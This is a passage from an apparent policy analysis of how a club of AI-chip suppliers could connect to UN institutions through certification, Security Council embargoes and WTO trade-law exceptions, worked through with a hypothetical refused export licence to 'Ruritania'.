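The Dialogue would have little time for review. Five-minute speeches from each of the 163 delegations in Geneva would have taken more than 13 hours. Suppliers would therefore have to publish their refusals and reasons well before the meeting and answer written questions. Given their stated priorities, governments would probably press the club to send more chips to poorer countries before they asked for stricter tests.

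The common understandings planned for 2027 could go further by stating, for example, that any country restricting AI hardware should publish its criteria and hear appeals. A club that accepted this statement would be loosely nested in the UN's aims. Getting it adopted would be hard. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). If each state independently had a 99 percent chance of accepting a text, all 193 would accept it only 14 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a club of five. Real governments influence one another, so the odds for an uncontroversial text are better.

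Certification would change the balance of power most. The agency would need inspectors and the consent of the states they visited. Its founders would also have to decide how far a certificate obliged suppliers to sell. Few suppliers would join if they had to sell to every certified country, but a certificate would do little for a country that suppliers could still refuse for any reason. A workable compromise would treat the certificate as settling the safety question but let suppliers refuse a sale on stated security grounds.

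Roberts and colleagues doubt that such an agency is viable. They argue that centralised mandates adapt badly to fast technical change and that large AI companies would try to capture the agency. Like Horowitz and Kahn, they also object that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks of nuclear technology, but this objection is weak for advanced chips. Capture is a more serious concern, and an agency that certified Nvidia's customers should not have the company on its board. Stokel-Walker notes that the UN's new AI for Good Global Commission includes executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft but has no seats for civil society.

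The Kimberley Process is a certification scheme for rough diamonds that began operating in 2003. Governments certify that the diamonds have not financed rebel armies, and members trade rough diamonds only with one another. The UN General Assembly endorsed the plan beforehand, but no UN agency runs it. The scheme's members decide by consensus, and since 2022 Russia has used this rule to prevent a debate about its own diamonds.

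**The Security Council** can order every UN member to stop selling something to a country. Such an order needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. In 2004 the Council required all states to pass laws, including export controls, to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. To require similar laws for AI, it would have to find a threat to international peace. The Panel's remark about collective security could help support that finding, though the Panel is not allowed to discuss military AI.

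An embargo by the Security Council would also bind Chinese chipmakers, which the club could not do on its own. In the joining condition, this would lower *s*, the share of the chips' value available outside the club. But the United States and China, which own most of the world's compute, could each veto action against itself or a friend. According to Roberts and colleagues, China's representative said at the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. China would therefore be unlikely to help enforce them.

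The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got around the veto by having UN sanctions return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this provision in 2025, though Russia and China rejected the result. A chip club could propose the same rule for countries that agree to it when they join. The club should also suspend chip deliveries without waiting for the Council, because otherwise a failed vote could protect the offender.

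### One refused licence

Suppose all four links exist and Ruritania, the lax importing state from the earlier examples, has reformed its regulator. The club has used the Panel's latest report to set a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which developers must give notice and test their models. Ruritania writes this requirement into law. Inspectors from the UN-linked agency trace several training runs through the regulator's files and issue a certificate.

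A Ruritanian company then orders 20,000 American-designed chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The US Commerce Department refuses the licence because it suspects that a Chinese company will rent the data centre. Taiwan doesn't object, but its approval isn't enough because American law covers the chips.

Ruritania appeals to the club. Since the certificate settles the safety question, Washington has to defend its refusal on security grounds. Three arbitrators from uninvolved countries hear the case, and they are allowed to see intelligence that is withheld from Ruritania. They ask whether the suspicion concerns this buyer, whether any evidence supports it, and whether a milder condition would be enough. They conclude that quarterly reports on the data centre's customers would address the concern, and tell Washington to grant the licence on that condition.

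Washington might still refuse the licence, and the arbitrators cannot supply the chips themselves. The club could release Ruritania from some of its own duties, as the WTO lets a country that wins a dispute retaliate, but weaker safety tests in Ruritania would put other countries at risk. Making the refusing supplier pay compensation would be better. The case would also appear in the club's report to the Dialogue, where other importing states could judge how far they could rely on their own certificates. The Security Council would have no role, since a refused licence does not threaten peace, though it would have one if inspectors found a Ruritanian programme to design biological weapons with AI.

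Speed matters in such a case because, if world AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6 times a year, a 14-month delay would reduce the order's share of the world total to about a third of its original level. A four-month appeal would leave that share at nearly three quarters of its original level.

### What trade law allows

Ruritania could also complain to the WTO. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) forbids members to restrict exports through bans, quotas or licences, though it allows export taxes. Refusing a chip licence would probably break this rule unless an exception applied. A surcharge on chips for countries outside the club would avoid Article XI, but it could still violate the duty to treat all WTO members alike. The United States also could not collect the surcharge as an export tax, because its constitution bans such taxes.

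Informal cooperation between suppliers can break the rule too. In 1986, the United States and Japan agreed that Japan would stop its companies from selling computer chips abroad below cost. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that the Japanese government's pressure on exporters breached Article XI, even though the pressure was not legally binding. In 2014, the WTO also ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths.

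GATT has two exceptions that a club might use. The first, Article XX, allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided that they do not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in the same position. A dispute over shrimp shows what this condition requires. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not make their fishing boats protect sea turtles. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim under a separate clause of Article XX on natural resources, but objected to how the United States had applied the ban. It had negotiated seriously with only some countries, demanded nearly identical rules from all of them, and given countries it refused no proper hearing, written reasons or appeal. After the United States corrected the main faults, the Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001.

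A chip club could learn a lot from that case, even though it concerned imports. The club would need to accept foreign rules that worked as well as its own, offer negotiations to every country and give each refused buyer a hearing. An independent certificate would help show that the club had treated similar countries alike. The club would still have to prove that refusing chips was "necessary", and Ruritania would argue that monitored deliveries would protect people equally well.

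Article XXI, the security exception, lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain cases, such as when trade supplies a military or during an emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that only the government invoking the exception can judge whether it applies. WTO panels have rejected this view since 2019, when a panel in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine ruled that panels can check whether such an emergency exists.

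This exception suits a denial coalition better than a conditional club. Suppliers can plausibly describe sales to a military rival as a security matter, but they would find it much harder to claim an emergency with a friendly country only because its AI law is weak. A conditional club would therefore have to rely mainly on Article XX, which requires fair treatment. Article XXI also covers action that carries out a state's duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace, so an embargo ordered by the Security Council would give suppliers a firm legal basis.

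China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, citing the ban on export restrictions among other rules. The United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. The complaint has led to no known ruling. Even a Chinese victory might have had little effect, because a losing government can block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. The body has had too few members since December 2019 because of American objections to new judges.

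A club that wanted legal certainty would be safer with a waiver than with an exception. Three quarters of WTO members can grant a waiver, though in practice they decide by consensus. They granted one for the Kimberley Process in 2003 and have renewed it since. China could resist a waiver for chips, so the club would probably get one only if it were open to China.

### Cover for a cartel, vetoes and forum shopping

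A club of suppliers that restricts sales looks a lot like a cartel, and links to the UN could make it more respectable without making it fairer. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that the UN must lead on AI governance, and Guterres says that it alone has the legitimacy to do so. Suppliers would like to share that legitimacy. Whether they deserve it depends on whether a UN body can ever produce a result they dislike. Evidence from the Panel and a yearly discussion leave suppliers in control of every sale, so on their own they would mostly make the club look legitimate. A certificate that suppliers had to respect, with an appeal like Ruritania's, would constrain them.

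The more authority a UN body has, however, the more a hostile government gains by blocking it. The risk depends on which decisions need the body's approval. If a UN board had to approve every suspension by consensus, a single member allied with the offender could keep chip shipments going. The club could avoid this by letting its decisions stand unless a large majority overturned them. It could also limit the UN's role to standards and certificates, decided by majority vote, and keep urgent suspensions for itself. Importing states might reasonably object that suppliers could then suspend shipments before justifying the decision, so suspensions should expire after a few months unless the agency confirms a breach.

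Forum shopping already happens in AI. Roberts and colleagues point out that four international bodies write technical standards for AI, which lets companies choose among them. A country that failed the club's inspection could likewise get a certificate from a more lenient organisation, but this would bring it chips only if that organisation's members had some to sell. The Carnegie Endowment argues that strict nuclear conditions worked because buyers had no alternative supplier, and warns that strict AI conditions could push countries towards China. As long as China has few chips to export, the club can keep its standards strict. It could reduce needless conflict by accepting tests from any institution that used agreed methods, in line with Chatham House's recommendation of compatible evaluations.

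The supplier states can also choose which forum to use, and the United States has the most options. It discusses AI incidents with China directly, deals with supply chains in Pax Silica and decides on chip licences alone. It would have little reason to accept a UN link unless that gave it something it could not get elsewhere, such as an embargo that also bound China's chipmakers.
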